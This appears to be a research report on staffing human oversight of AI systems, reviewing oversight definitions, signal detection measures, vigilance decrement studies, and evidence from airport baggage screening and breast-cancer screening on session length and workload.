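# Staffing human oversight of AI: shifts, skills and workload

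## What does a person who oversees an AI system do?

People who oversee an AI system watch, assist or check it, and can step in when something goes wrong. Many organisations deploy AI systems on the condition that somebody does this work, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. These organisations must decide whom to appoint, what to teach them, how long to keep them at the screen and how many of them to hire. There is little direct research on these questions, and what exists is recent. Much of the evidence comes from older monitoring jobs such as baggage screening, mammography, air traffic control and patient monitoring, and its value depends on how closely those jobs resemble overseeing AI.

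A person who oversees an AI system is assigned to watch, assist or check it, and has the power to intervene. A working definition of oversight came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, which Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. In the participants' full framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The aim is to reduce risk sufficiently, and they judge effectiveness by how far the likelihood and severity of harm fall. Oversight does not arise incidentally, they argue, so an organisation has to designate particular people, train them and give them a place in its structure. An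 employee who happens to spot a chatbot's mistake is therefore not an overseer.

Gaube and colleagues also divide the work into layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient works in the real-time layer. A system designer who tracks the tool's performance across many patients, and retrains it if accuracy drifts, works in the systemic layer, while a compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. Shifts and breaks matter most for the radiologist, because a lapse of attention can affect a patient the same day.

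### Approval, correction and delayed review

Engineers and lawyers often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the system produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, change or override them from outside. In one of the paper's examples, a driver is in the loop for lane changes, because the car needs the driver to confirm each one, but on the loop for routing, because the car picks its own route unless the driver objects.

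Managers soon notice a shortage of people to approve an AI system's actions, because work stops and a queue builds up. They may not notice a shortage of people to correct the system until harm occurs, because the system keeps running. But a growing queue also tempts approvers to accept cases without proper review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) documents this among users of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports in its analysis. In 80 reports, users had allowed every action without a prompt because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompts showed commands but not their effects on files, so users could not make an informed choice. These people were working at their own computers and had not been assigned to review anything, so the figures do not measure how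 often paid reviewers would do the same.

Baum and Laux conclude that someone who clicks "approve" without judgment provides no oversight, and they reserve the term "human oversight" for the corrective position. They accept that one person can hold both positions, but see a risk that someone who helps to run a process loses the distance needed to criticise it. Staffing plans still have to cover approvers, because a person who approves outputs all day needs time, knowledge and attention as much as a person who watches from outside.

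What an overseer can do also depends on timing. In real-time oversight, a person can act before an output takes effect. In delayed review, the person reads logs or audits afterwards and can change only the system's future behaviour. A check made hours later still counts as real-time if the output has not yet taken effect, as when an office holds back a day's decisions until somebody has checked the batch. Some actions, such as a car's emergency braking, are too fast for a person to correct. The most a person can do then is adjust the system's settings beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight.

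### Three forms of oversight work

Live monitoring means watching a running system continuously to notice when something goes wrong. Baum and Laux describe a safety operator who follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. The robots navigate and pick items by themselves while the operator watches camera feeds and summary figures, and steps in when they judge it necessary.

On-request assistance means waiting for the system to request help and answering each request. Langer and colleagues report that a working group at the Dagstuhl seminar sketched the role of a remote overseer responsible for the driverless vehicles in a defined area. The vehicles escalate critical situations but make the most urgent decisions themselves. The overseer can choose a route, contact a task force or put a vehicle into a safe state. Each request interrupts the overseer's other work, and the overseer has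 not seen what led up to it. The group therefore wanted each request to include the vehicle's type and location, the reason for the call and the possible actions.

In queue review, a person approves or checks a system's outputs one after another, at a pace they at least partly control. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and the tutors read anonymised logs of the conversations, looked for undesired behaviour and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The students had already received the answers, so this was delayed review.

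| | Live monitoring | On-request assistance | Queue review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the pace | The running system | The system's requests, which can arrive together | Largely the reviewer, within a quota or deadline |
| How long the evidence stays visible | Often seconds, unless the system keeps a record | While the request is open, though the situation may change | As long as the reviewer needs |
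| Time to respond | Until the harm happens, often seconds or minutes | As long as the system can wait safely | Hours or days, if the organisation holds the output back |

Some jobs mix these types of oversight. The seminar also discussed a control room whose staff would watch patients talk to a psychotherapy chatbot and intervene if necessary. This is live monitoring, but the written conversation stays on the screen, so an overseer who looks up late can still read the alarming passage. Among older jobs, nurses watching patient monitors do live monitoring, and radiologists reading a stack of mammograms do queue review. Baggage screeners inspect one image at a time, but waiting passengers put pressure on them to work quickly. Air traffic controllers monitor continuously but also direct the traffic, which keeps them busier than someone who only watches.

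### What an overseer needs

EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that including a human is unlikely by itself to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that overseers are effective if and only if they have the power to intervene, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Staffing levels act mainly on the power to intervene, skill on knowledge, and shift length on self-control.

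Power to intervene means that the overseer can make a relevant difference. A factory robot may need a working stop button, whereas for a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its output. The overseer also needs time to act, because someone with a split second to override an output may not manage to press the button. An overseer with three urgent requests open at once has much the same problem with two of them, whatever authority the job description grants.

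A person overseeing an AI system needs to know what it is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Sterz and colleagues expect training and subject expertise to improve this knowledge. Putting more information on the screen helps less. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a standard step-by-step record, they missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. The task resembles queue review, where a reviewer's confidence may also be poor evidence of skill.

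Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying focused on the job. Sterz and colleagues imagine a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to watch that a normal person's mind wanders, and they conclude that such oversight would fail. Oversight also fails when the overseer is severely short of sleep. Long stretches without a break can also cause a vigilance decrement, in which people detect less or respond more slowly the longer they work. A worn-out overseer may miss an event despite having full authority and years of experience.

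An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk. A hiring manager's duties may conflict if they must both pick the strongest candidates and guard against unfair rankings. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), designing the job to be motivating and satisfying makes fitting intentions more likely, though it cannot keep out someone who means harm.

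The conditions also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than overseers who had one. This finding is about what people felt and does not show whether they would have caught fewer errors. Sterz and colleagues derive the four conditions by argument and do not establish how much of each is enough. An organisation can use their list to identify a post that nobody could fill well, but to set the length of a shift it has to measure how well its overseers detect errors.

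### Measuring detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, to analyse how people detect AI errors. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from sound outputs, from the response threshold, which is how much evidence the person needs before flagging an error.

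Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, so the prevalence of errors is 1%. The overseer catches 80% of the wrong outputs (the hit rate) and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones (the false alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound outputs | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

If 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, an overseer who catches 80% of errors and mistakenly flags 5% of correct outputs will raise about 58 flags, of which only about one in seven points to a real error. That ratio depends heavily on how common errors are. If 100 of the outputs were wrong and both rates stayed the same, the overseer would catch 80 errors and raise 45 false alarms, so nearly two in three flags would be right. The percentage of correct decisions is a poor measure of performance here, because the overseer in the first case is right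 about 95% of the time, while someone who approved every output unread would be right 99% of the time without catching any errors.

Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the usual formulas. Sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), and the threshold is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], where z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal curve. For a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the z values are 0.84 and −1.64, which gives a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4. A d′ of zero would mean the overseer could not tell errors from sound outputs at all. A positive c means the overseer leans towards letting outputs pass.

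A manager can ask this overseer to be more suspicious, which lowers the threshold but doesn't change sensitivity. Under the same formulas, a hit rate of 90% then means a false alarm rate of about 11%. The overseer catches 9 errors instead of 8 but raises about 113 false alarms instead of 50. If each false alarm takes five minutes to clear, catching the extra error takes more than five extra hours of staff time.

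Whether that is worth paying depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, and sets the best threshold by the value of correct decisions and the cost of mistakes. In the standard version of the rule, the overseer should flag an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a sound one:

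β = [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × [(value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

At a prevalence of 1%, the first fraction is 99. The overseer in the example has a β of about 2.7, which is optimal only if the stakes in a wrong output are about 36 times those in a sound one. An organisation that considers a miss a thousand times worse than a false alarm should want far more flags and enough staff to handle them. According to the same work, a test that scores only hits rewards excessive flagging, since anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything.

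Separating sensitivity from threshold also helps explain a miss. Nartker and colleagues briefly showed people a cross to judge and, on one trial, an unexpected red line. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual, but when asked which side the line had been on, 64% of that group answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In later experiments, which included trials with no extra object, people were cautious about reporting what they had seen. The set-up only loosely resembles live monitoring, because each person saw one surprise and had nothing at stake. Still, an overseer who saw a problem and held back needs different help from one who never saw it. Rest or training may improve sensitivity, while making it less trouble to raise a flag may lower the threshold.

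These measures fit queue review best, because the outputs a reviewer checks are easy to count. Live monitoring offers no natural way to count correct outputs, so false alarms per hour are often more practical to measure. In on-request assistance, the system decides whether to ask for help before any person sees the case. If a vehicle calls for help in 90% of the situations where it should, and the remote overseer handles 80% of those calls correctly, together they handle 72% of those situations correctly, and even a perfect overseer could not raise that above 90%.

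## Why does attention fall during long monitoring?

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators had trained extensively and had every reason to do well, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched their screens. Mackworth's experiments, published in 1948, began laboratory research on this decline, known as the vigilance decrement. The experiments closely resemble live monitoring because the signal is rare and brief and leaves no record.

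### Mackworth's clock

Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white clock face, one step every second, and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than about 1% of the pointer's movements were double jumps.

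*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports on participants who kept watch for two hours without a break. Their detection accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then declined only a little more in the third and fourth half-hours.

Mackworth also tried ways of preventing the decline. People who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered fully. Others were told to wait for a telephone message during the watch. They did worse overall, but improved sharply after an hour, when they received the call and were encouraged to try harder. Warning participants to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a "danger zone" made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, whereas urging people to be especially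 attentive had no effect. The telephone call may therefore have helped more by interrupting the watch than by encouraging people.

How quickly attention falls depends on the task, so half an hour is not a fixed limit. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that, when the signal was stationary, the decline in detection was small and essentially complete within about 35 minutes. Declines were larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. None of the studies met Teichner's original standards. Most gave participants too little practice, and few established how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. Later experiments produced a decline within five minutes when the task was demanding enough.

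### What speeds or slows the decline

The rate at which items arrive strongly affects monitoring, even when most items need no response. When items arrive faster, people detect fewer signals and their performance usually falls more steeply over time, even if the share of items that are signals stays the same. Irregular timing also makes detection worse, because people cannot rest briefly between items.

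Memory load can add to the effect of speed. In a 1979 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Parasuraman played people 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to judge it. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Sensitivity fell only among those who had to remember the usual loudness and heard 30 sounds a minute. An overseer who judges a robot's movements against a remembered normal pattern is in a similar position. Showing the normal pattern beside the live one would remove some of the memory load.

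Stronger signals are easier to detect and make performance steadier. When experimenters made sounds louder halfway through a session, people detected more signals from then on. Longer signals also help, up to about four seconds. People detect signals less well when they are unsure when or where one will appear, and they tend to watch the places where they have seen the most signals. Someone monitoring an AI system that fails in unfamiliar ways faces both kinds of uncertainty.

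Studies conflict on how a task's complexity affects the decline in attention. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, performance fell from the first signal. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed signals throughout. Training may explain part of the difference. Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could recognise certain signals almost automatically, and performance on those signals then held steady.

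These findings apply less directly to queue review. Broadbent, an early theorist in the field, concluded in *Decision and Stress* that detection does not decline when signals stay in view, as the outputs in a review queue usually do. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) distinguish vigilance, or watching for rare events, from sustained attention, or processing a busy stream of information. They compare vigilance to driving on an empty motorway and sustained attention to driving through a city at rush hour. Live monitoring of a reliable system is mostly vigilance, while reading one AI output after another is closer to sustained attention.

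### Do people see less, or report less?

In a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, summarised by Klein and Feltmate, See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions. They calculated the effect size for each condition as sensitivity in the first period minus sensitivity in the last, divided by a measure of the variation in scores. The average was 0.71. This does not mean that people missed 71% more signals, and it cannot be converted into missed errors per shift.

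| Information needed for the judgment | Rate of items | Type of signal | Conditions | Mean effect size |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| All in view or hearing | Low | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
| All in view or hearing | Low | Symbolic | 1 | 0.00 |
| All in view or hearing | High | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| All in view or hearing | High | Symbolic | 30 | 0.47 |
| Partly in memory | Low | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
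| Partly in memory | Low | Symbolic | 3 | 0.78 |
| Partly in memory | High | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
| Partly in memory | High | Symbolic | 5 | 0.76 |

Sensory signals are changes in properties such as brightness or loudness, while symbolic signals are letters, digits or similar material. Someone who checks an AI agent's written actions against a remembered policy is comparing symbolic signals with something held in memory, and only eight conditions in the table involve both. When See and colleagues modelled all the conditions together, faster streams brought much larger losses for symbolic signals in full view and for sensory signals that depended on memory. The predicted loss shrank slightly at faster speeds for sensory signals in full view and for symbolic signals that depended on memory.

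Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity falls during long monitoring. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline in performance to a higher response threshold, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to lower sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues later argued that many apparent losses of sensitivity are artefacts, because people in modern experiments raise so few false alarms.

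Suppose a person's sensitivity stays at a d′ of 4 throughout a session, but their threshold, c, rises from 1 to 1.5. Their hit rate falls from 84% to 69%, and their false alarm rate from about 0.13% to 0.02%. With only 200 sound items in each part of the session, most people like this would raise no false alarms in either part. The formula for d′ does not work with a false alarm rate of zero, so the analyst has to substitute a small number. If they use the same number for both parts, d′ appears to fall by 0.5 although it has not changed.

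To get around this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged creatures and added words for other animals to prompt false alarms. Comparing responses to the two kinds of word showed that people's threshold for responding had risen but their sensitivity had not fallen. Fraulini and colleagues dispute the argument, and Klein and Feltmate think it is unjustified to reject sensitivity loss for every kind of monitoring.

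A person who stops looking at the display records neither hits nor false alarms for a while, which can look like a change in both threshold and sensitivity. Newer methods estimate these lapses separately. With one of these methods, McCarley and Yamani found lower sensitivity, a higher threshold and more lapses. When other researchers applied the same method to a larger set of data, lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a 2026 paper by McCarley, Gyles and colleagues that found changes in threshold, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity. The average of 0.71 therefore probably overstates the loss of sensitivity, though people do catch fewer signals.

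### Five explanations

The explanations differ over whether monitoring is too demanding, too dull or less attractive than doing something else. Some of the predictions below are inferred from an explanation rather than taken from its supporters' published statements.

| Explanation | Why detection falls | Breaks | Task variety | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Continuous effort uses up a limited capacity | Rest restores the capacity | Helps only if the new activity is less taxing | Heavier work causes a steeper decline |
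| Understimulation | Monotony lowers arousal | Any interruption helps, even without rest | Helps | Very light work causes a steeper decline |
| Mind wandering | Control over attention weakens and thoughts drift elsewhere | Help by bringing the task back to mind | Helps if it holds the person's interest | Absorbing work limits drift, unless it strains control |
| Shifting allocation of effort | Something else comes to seem more worthwhile | Help by giving time for competing activities | Helps if it makes the job more rewarding, but may draw effort away from monitoring | Depends on what the extra effort brings |
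| Changed response threshold | People expect fewer signals and demand more evidence | Little effect unless expectations change | Little effect | Matters mainly if it changes how common signals seem |

Practice sessions help explain the change in threshold. They often contain many signals, so people start the real task expecting too many, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this idea. If it is right, an overseer whose training was full of AI errors may become less willing to flag anything after some quiet hours, even if they are not tired.

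Mackworth's half-hour break fits most of the explanations, so it does little to distinguish between them. The telephone call is more informative because it improved performance without giving people any rest. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and slow responses. A pause that short seems unlikely to restore much depleted capacity, although supporters of the depletion explanation rarely say how quickly recovery should happen. Arousal may also play a role, since stimulants reversed the decline in rats and caffeine reduced it in jumping spiders.

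The effect of fast streams supports the depletion explanation, but Adams's participants had many sources to watch and still performed steadily, which fits understimulation better. Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demand helps only up to a fairly low level, after which performance worsens and the decline returns. Attention may therefore fall when people have either too little work or too much.

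Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, tested the rival explanations in two experiments with 123 participants. People responded to targets for about 12 minutes while performing a tracking task in a driving simulator. If depletion is the cause, the decline should be clearest when targets come quickly. If understimulation is the cause, it should be clearest when they come slowly. If people are shifting their effort, one task may improve while the other gets worse. The timing of the decline differed between measures, especially at the faster rate, and they concluded that all three explanations had some support. A manager therefore cannot tell from these results which cause dominates in a particular control room.

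### Mind wandering and motivation

In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025), 310 students watched digits on a screen for ten minutes. They pressed a key for every digit except 3, which appeared on about 5% of trials. The task paused 15 times so that they could report where their attention had been.

Students' accuracy fell by about 7% from the first third of the task to the last, while ratings of mind wandering rose by 26%. Students with larger increases in mind wandering also tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two changes. Those who reported more motivation and interest had smaller increases in mind wandering and response-time variability, but their accuracy did not fall significantly less.

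Lupiáñez and colleagues interpret these findings and another recent study as evidence that attention falls because of lower motivation rather than depleted capacity. Schwartzman's experiment does not establish this, because the students rated their motivation after the task, and those who had done badly might have reported less of it. The task also required almost constant key presses, whereas an overseer may do nothing for long periods. Shalev adds that declines over minutes and declines over an hour may be different phenomena.

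### Supervising an autopilot

*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest laboratory match to AI oversight. Twelve volunteers aged 24 to 31 supervised a simulated autopilot on a simplified aircraft display, which showed altitude, speed, heading and flap position. All four readings fluctuated slightly, and occasionally the autopilot made a larger change that lasted three seconds. The volunteers had to notice each large change, compare its direction from memory with that of the previous one, and reject it as an error if the directions differed. The task therefore combined live monitoring with approval decisions.

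The session lasted about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle, and included 154 changes. The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. Ficarella and colleagues made short waits the most common so that people could not tell from a long wait alone that a change was due.

People responded more slowly after longer waits. If the model's estimate is in seconds, responses were about a quarter of a second slower after the longest wait than after the shortest. Accuracy averaged 90% and did not clearly change with the length of the wait or time on task. Responses did not slow over the session and may have become slightly faster.

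After longer waits, the volunteers moved their gaze less often and looked at each point for longer, which suggests that they were exploring the display less. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, which usually indicates falling alertness. A program that used eye movements to predict whether the next response would be slow or fast was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its predictions are too inaccurate for a supervisor to use in deciding when a particular person needs relief.

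The slower responses after long waits fit understimulation or mind wandering, and the stable performance over 90 minutes offers little support for depletion. But the break may have restored the volunteers' attention, and 12 people are too few to rule out a modest decline. The analysis also left out the roughly 10% of trials without a response. People who have stopped paying attention may not respond at all, so the reported accuracy can't show whether the volunteers missed more changes late in the session. The changes also came about every 35 seconds on average, while someone supervising a reliable AI system might wait hours for an error.

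### More activity or less?

Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single explanation accounts for the vigilance decrement, and attentional control, motivation, mind wandering and the surroundings all interact. Depletion remains a plausible explanation for the decrement in fast work that relies on memory. Understimulation and mind wandering better explain why attention drifts from a display where little happens. In either setting, people may also detect less because their threshold for reporting a signal rises.

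The best job design depends on which explanation is right. If understimulation is the main problem, an operator who watches warehouse robots may do better with a second duty, such as answering the robots' requests for help. If depletion is the problem, that duty will make things worse, and the operator needs fewer robots or a slower stream of information. If the threshold has risen, the operator may need feedback and a realistic idea of how often errors occur.

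Breaks are a safer choice than extra activity while the cause is uncertain, since most of the explanations predict that breaks help. To test extra activity, an organisation could give some overseers a small additional duty and compare their hit and false alarm rates with those of colleagues who only watch.

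## How long can trained staff inspect before they miss more?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) limits how long security officers at airports in the European Union may look at X-ray images without a pause. Officers who screen cabin baggage should "normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then stay away from the images for at least ten minutes, either on a break or at another post, such as searching bags by hand. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Screeners of hold baggage and cargo have the same limit.

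The 20-minute limit does not appear to come from studies of baggage screening, which closely resembles queue review. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) describes the limit as a precaution without a clear empirical basis. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) cites an airport security expert who thinks it probably came from laboratory research on vigilance.

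American screeners work at the X-ray machine for 30 minutes at a time, with about an hour away from it between sessions. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, could not establish where that limit came from, although people who are asked about it often point to the same laboratory research. Airports have reason to want a better answer because some now put screeners in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, and each change of post adds walking time.

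### An hour without a break

In the 2020 simulation, 71 professional screeners inspected images of cabin bags for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, while the other worked without breaks. Everyone took the test twice, a few weeks apart. One in eight bags contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and half did in the other.

Neither group's performance fell over the hour, and the breaks made no difference to hits or false alarms. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because people were warming up or getting used to the test. But screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress. Buser warns that this distress might affect performance in the long run, which a one-hour test cannot show.

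The screeners' threshold for reporting a threat shifted during the first 20 minutes and then settled. False alarms fell when threats were less common and rose when half the bags held one. The researchers had told the screeners in advance what proportion of bags would hold a threat, but they adjusted only as they experienced it.

A moving threshold makes the choice of measure important. The usual formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally for bags with and without a threat. Buser and colleagues found that it varies more for bags with a threat, and recommend a measure that allows for the difference. Its standard formula is:

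dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with a threat. They estimated s at 0.65. Suppose a reviewer with this s starts with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, then becomes more reluctant to flag errors, so that the rates fall to 72% and 2%. Then dₐ stays at about 2.3, but d′ rises from about 2.5 to 2.6. An organisation that tracked only d′ could mistake this reluctance for an improvement in skill.

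Missing a bomb in a simulation harms nobody, and real threats are far rarer than one bag in eight. An hour may also be too short to reveal a decline. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues (2007) analysed data from 66 professional screeners who worked without breaks for four hours or until they had judged 1,000 images. Hits and false alarms both fell, while sensitivity did not clearly change. The hit rate first fell significantly below its first-hour level in the third hour. Screeners also spent less time searching each image from the second hour on. Because the data were grouped into one-hour blocks, they cannot show whether detection changed within the first hour.

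### When images come quickly

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) studied this question at a working airport in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. They assigned screeners at random to two groups and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. Of these, 22 could work for up to an hour and stop earlier if they felt tired, while 19 kept to about 20 minutes. All worked in a remote room, and over four months they inspected 436,512 images. Software inserted pictures of banned items into some images, so the researchers could calculate a hit rate.

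Among the screeners who could work for an hour, the hit rate held steady at low and average loads, measured in images per minute, but fell during the session at high load. At every load, screeners decided faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search the longer they worked.

Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern in 2016, in sessions of up to 30 minutes. Buser and colleagues report that screeners in that study who judged more than 5.4 images a minute started with a hit rate of 94%, which fell to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Their miss rate therefore roughly doubled, from 6% to 13%, and most of the increase came after 20 minutes, when the European rule would have given them a rest. This is the best support for the 20-minute limit from an actual airport, but it applies only to busy periods.

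A much larger study, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), analysed 642,035 images with inserted threats, which 1,482 screeners had judged in sessions of about 20 minutes. Even within the limit, the hit rate fell slightly as sessions went on, and it fell faster at high load. The hit rate was about one percentage point higher in a remote room than at the noisy checkpoint, but it declined equally in both places.

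The hit rates below are calculated from the two teams' published coefficients. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation before and after the average time on task, and "low" and "high" load mean one standard deviation below and above the average load.

| Load | Buser and colleagues, early | Buser and colleagues, late | Latscha and colleagues, early | Latscha and colleagues, late |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
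| Low | 86.8% | 88.4% | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| Average | 86.9% | 85.2% | 87.2% | 86.6% |
| High | 86.9% | 81.4% | 87.1% | 86.3% |

"Late" means a later point in the first study, because its sessions could last three times as long. The changes at low and average load there were too small to distinguish from chance. With 22 people, the study could easily have missed a decline of half a percentage point, so its steady hit rate at average load does not contradict the larger study.

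Both studies define load as the number of images a screener judged, so it mixes pressure from the queue with the screener's own haste. Latscha and colleagues could calculate only a daily average, which hides short rushes. Neither team knew the true false alarm rate, so they could not tell whether screeners were becoming less able to see threats or less willing to report them.

Buser and colleagues suggest considering limits of 30 or 40 minutes if trials in other remote rooms, and then at checkpoints, give similar results. The screeners' own preferences were close to this. Their sessions averaged about 35 minutes, and the 15 who answered a survey put the ideal length at 32 minutes on average and the point where screening became difficult at 39. Only about 15% of images at this airport arrived at high load, so an airport with longer rushes could miss more under a flat 40-minute limit. A limit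 that shortens when images come quickly would fit the evidence better.

The amount of work in a 20-minute session also varies greatly between people. Speed and colleagues, at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, had 187 screeners from six American airports inspect bags for two hours without a break. Each screener inspected between 85 and 1,000 bags, with an average of 467. At those rates, the slowest would inspect about 14 bags in 20 minutes and the fastest about 167. Different rules for stopping the conveyor belt may explain part of the gap. The researchers planned to track hits and false alarms in five-minute steps, but their paper and slides describe only the design and the size of the dataset. Without detection results, they don't show whether two hours is too long.

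### Two hundred mammograms in a row

Breast screening provides larger samples and a better record of what people missed. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England, read by 360 specialists. They counted the cancers found at screening and those discovered within the next three years. They measured time on task by the number of cases each specialist had read since their last break of at least 20 minutes.

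The specialists' rate of cancer detection did not fall significantly over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that difference amounts to 28,400 recalls. The specialists' average time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55.

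After a break, readers became more inclined to recall women again, so they were most likely to raise a false alarm when rested. The recall rate started at about 5% after a gap of at least eight hours, and at 4.7% when the analysis also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes.

*Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. As the radiologists worked through a batch, they caught a slightly smaller share of cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

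| Cases since the last break | Recall rate, England | Hit rate, Norway | False alarms per 1,000 readings, Norway |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start (England) or 10 (Norway) | 4.66% | 88.6% | 54 |
| 40 | 3.99% | 88.0% | 51 |
| 100 | 3.69% | 86.9% | 46 |
| 200 | 3.24% | 84.8% | 39 |

The two countries' results conflict less than they seem to. In the English model, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The Norwegian radiologists detected 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at case 10 and 3.6 at case 200, a fall of 10%. The English data therefore do not establish a decline, but they cannot rule out one as large as Norway's.

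Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers in both countries became stricter as they went on, requiring stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman. If English readers start out recalling many women with minimal signs, becoming stricter mostly spares healthy women from recall. In Norway, the same change may have led readers to miss some cancers. Norwegian radiologists also read faster than English readers, so they had less time to spare when they sped up. Backmann and colleagues estimate that shorter reading times account for 17% of the decline in detected cancers.

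Between cases 10 and 200, the Norwegian radiologists flagged 0.4 fewer cancers and raised 15 fewer false alarms per 1,000 readings, or about 38 fewer false alarms for each cancer they no longer flagged. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Two radiologists read every examination in Norway, and the study could count a miss only if the other radiologist had flagged the cancer, so all the women whose cancers it counted as missed still received a diagnosis. An organisation with a single reviewer for each AI output would have no second reader to catch a miss.

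### Selection effects

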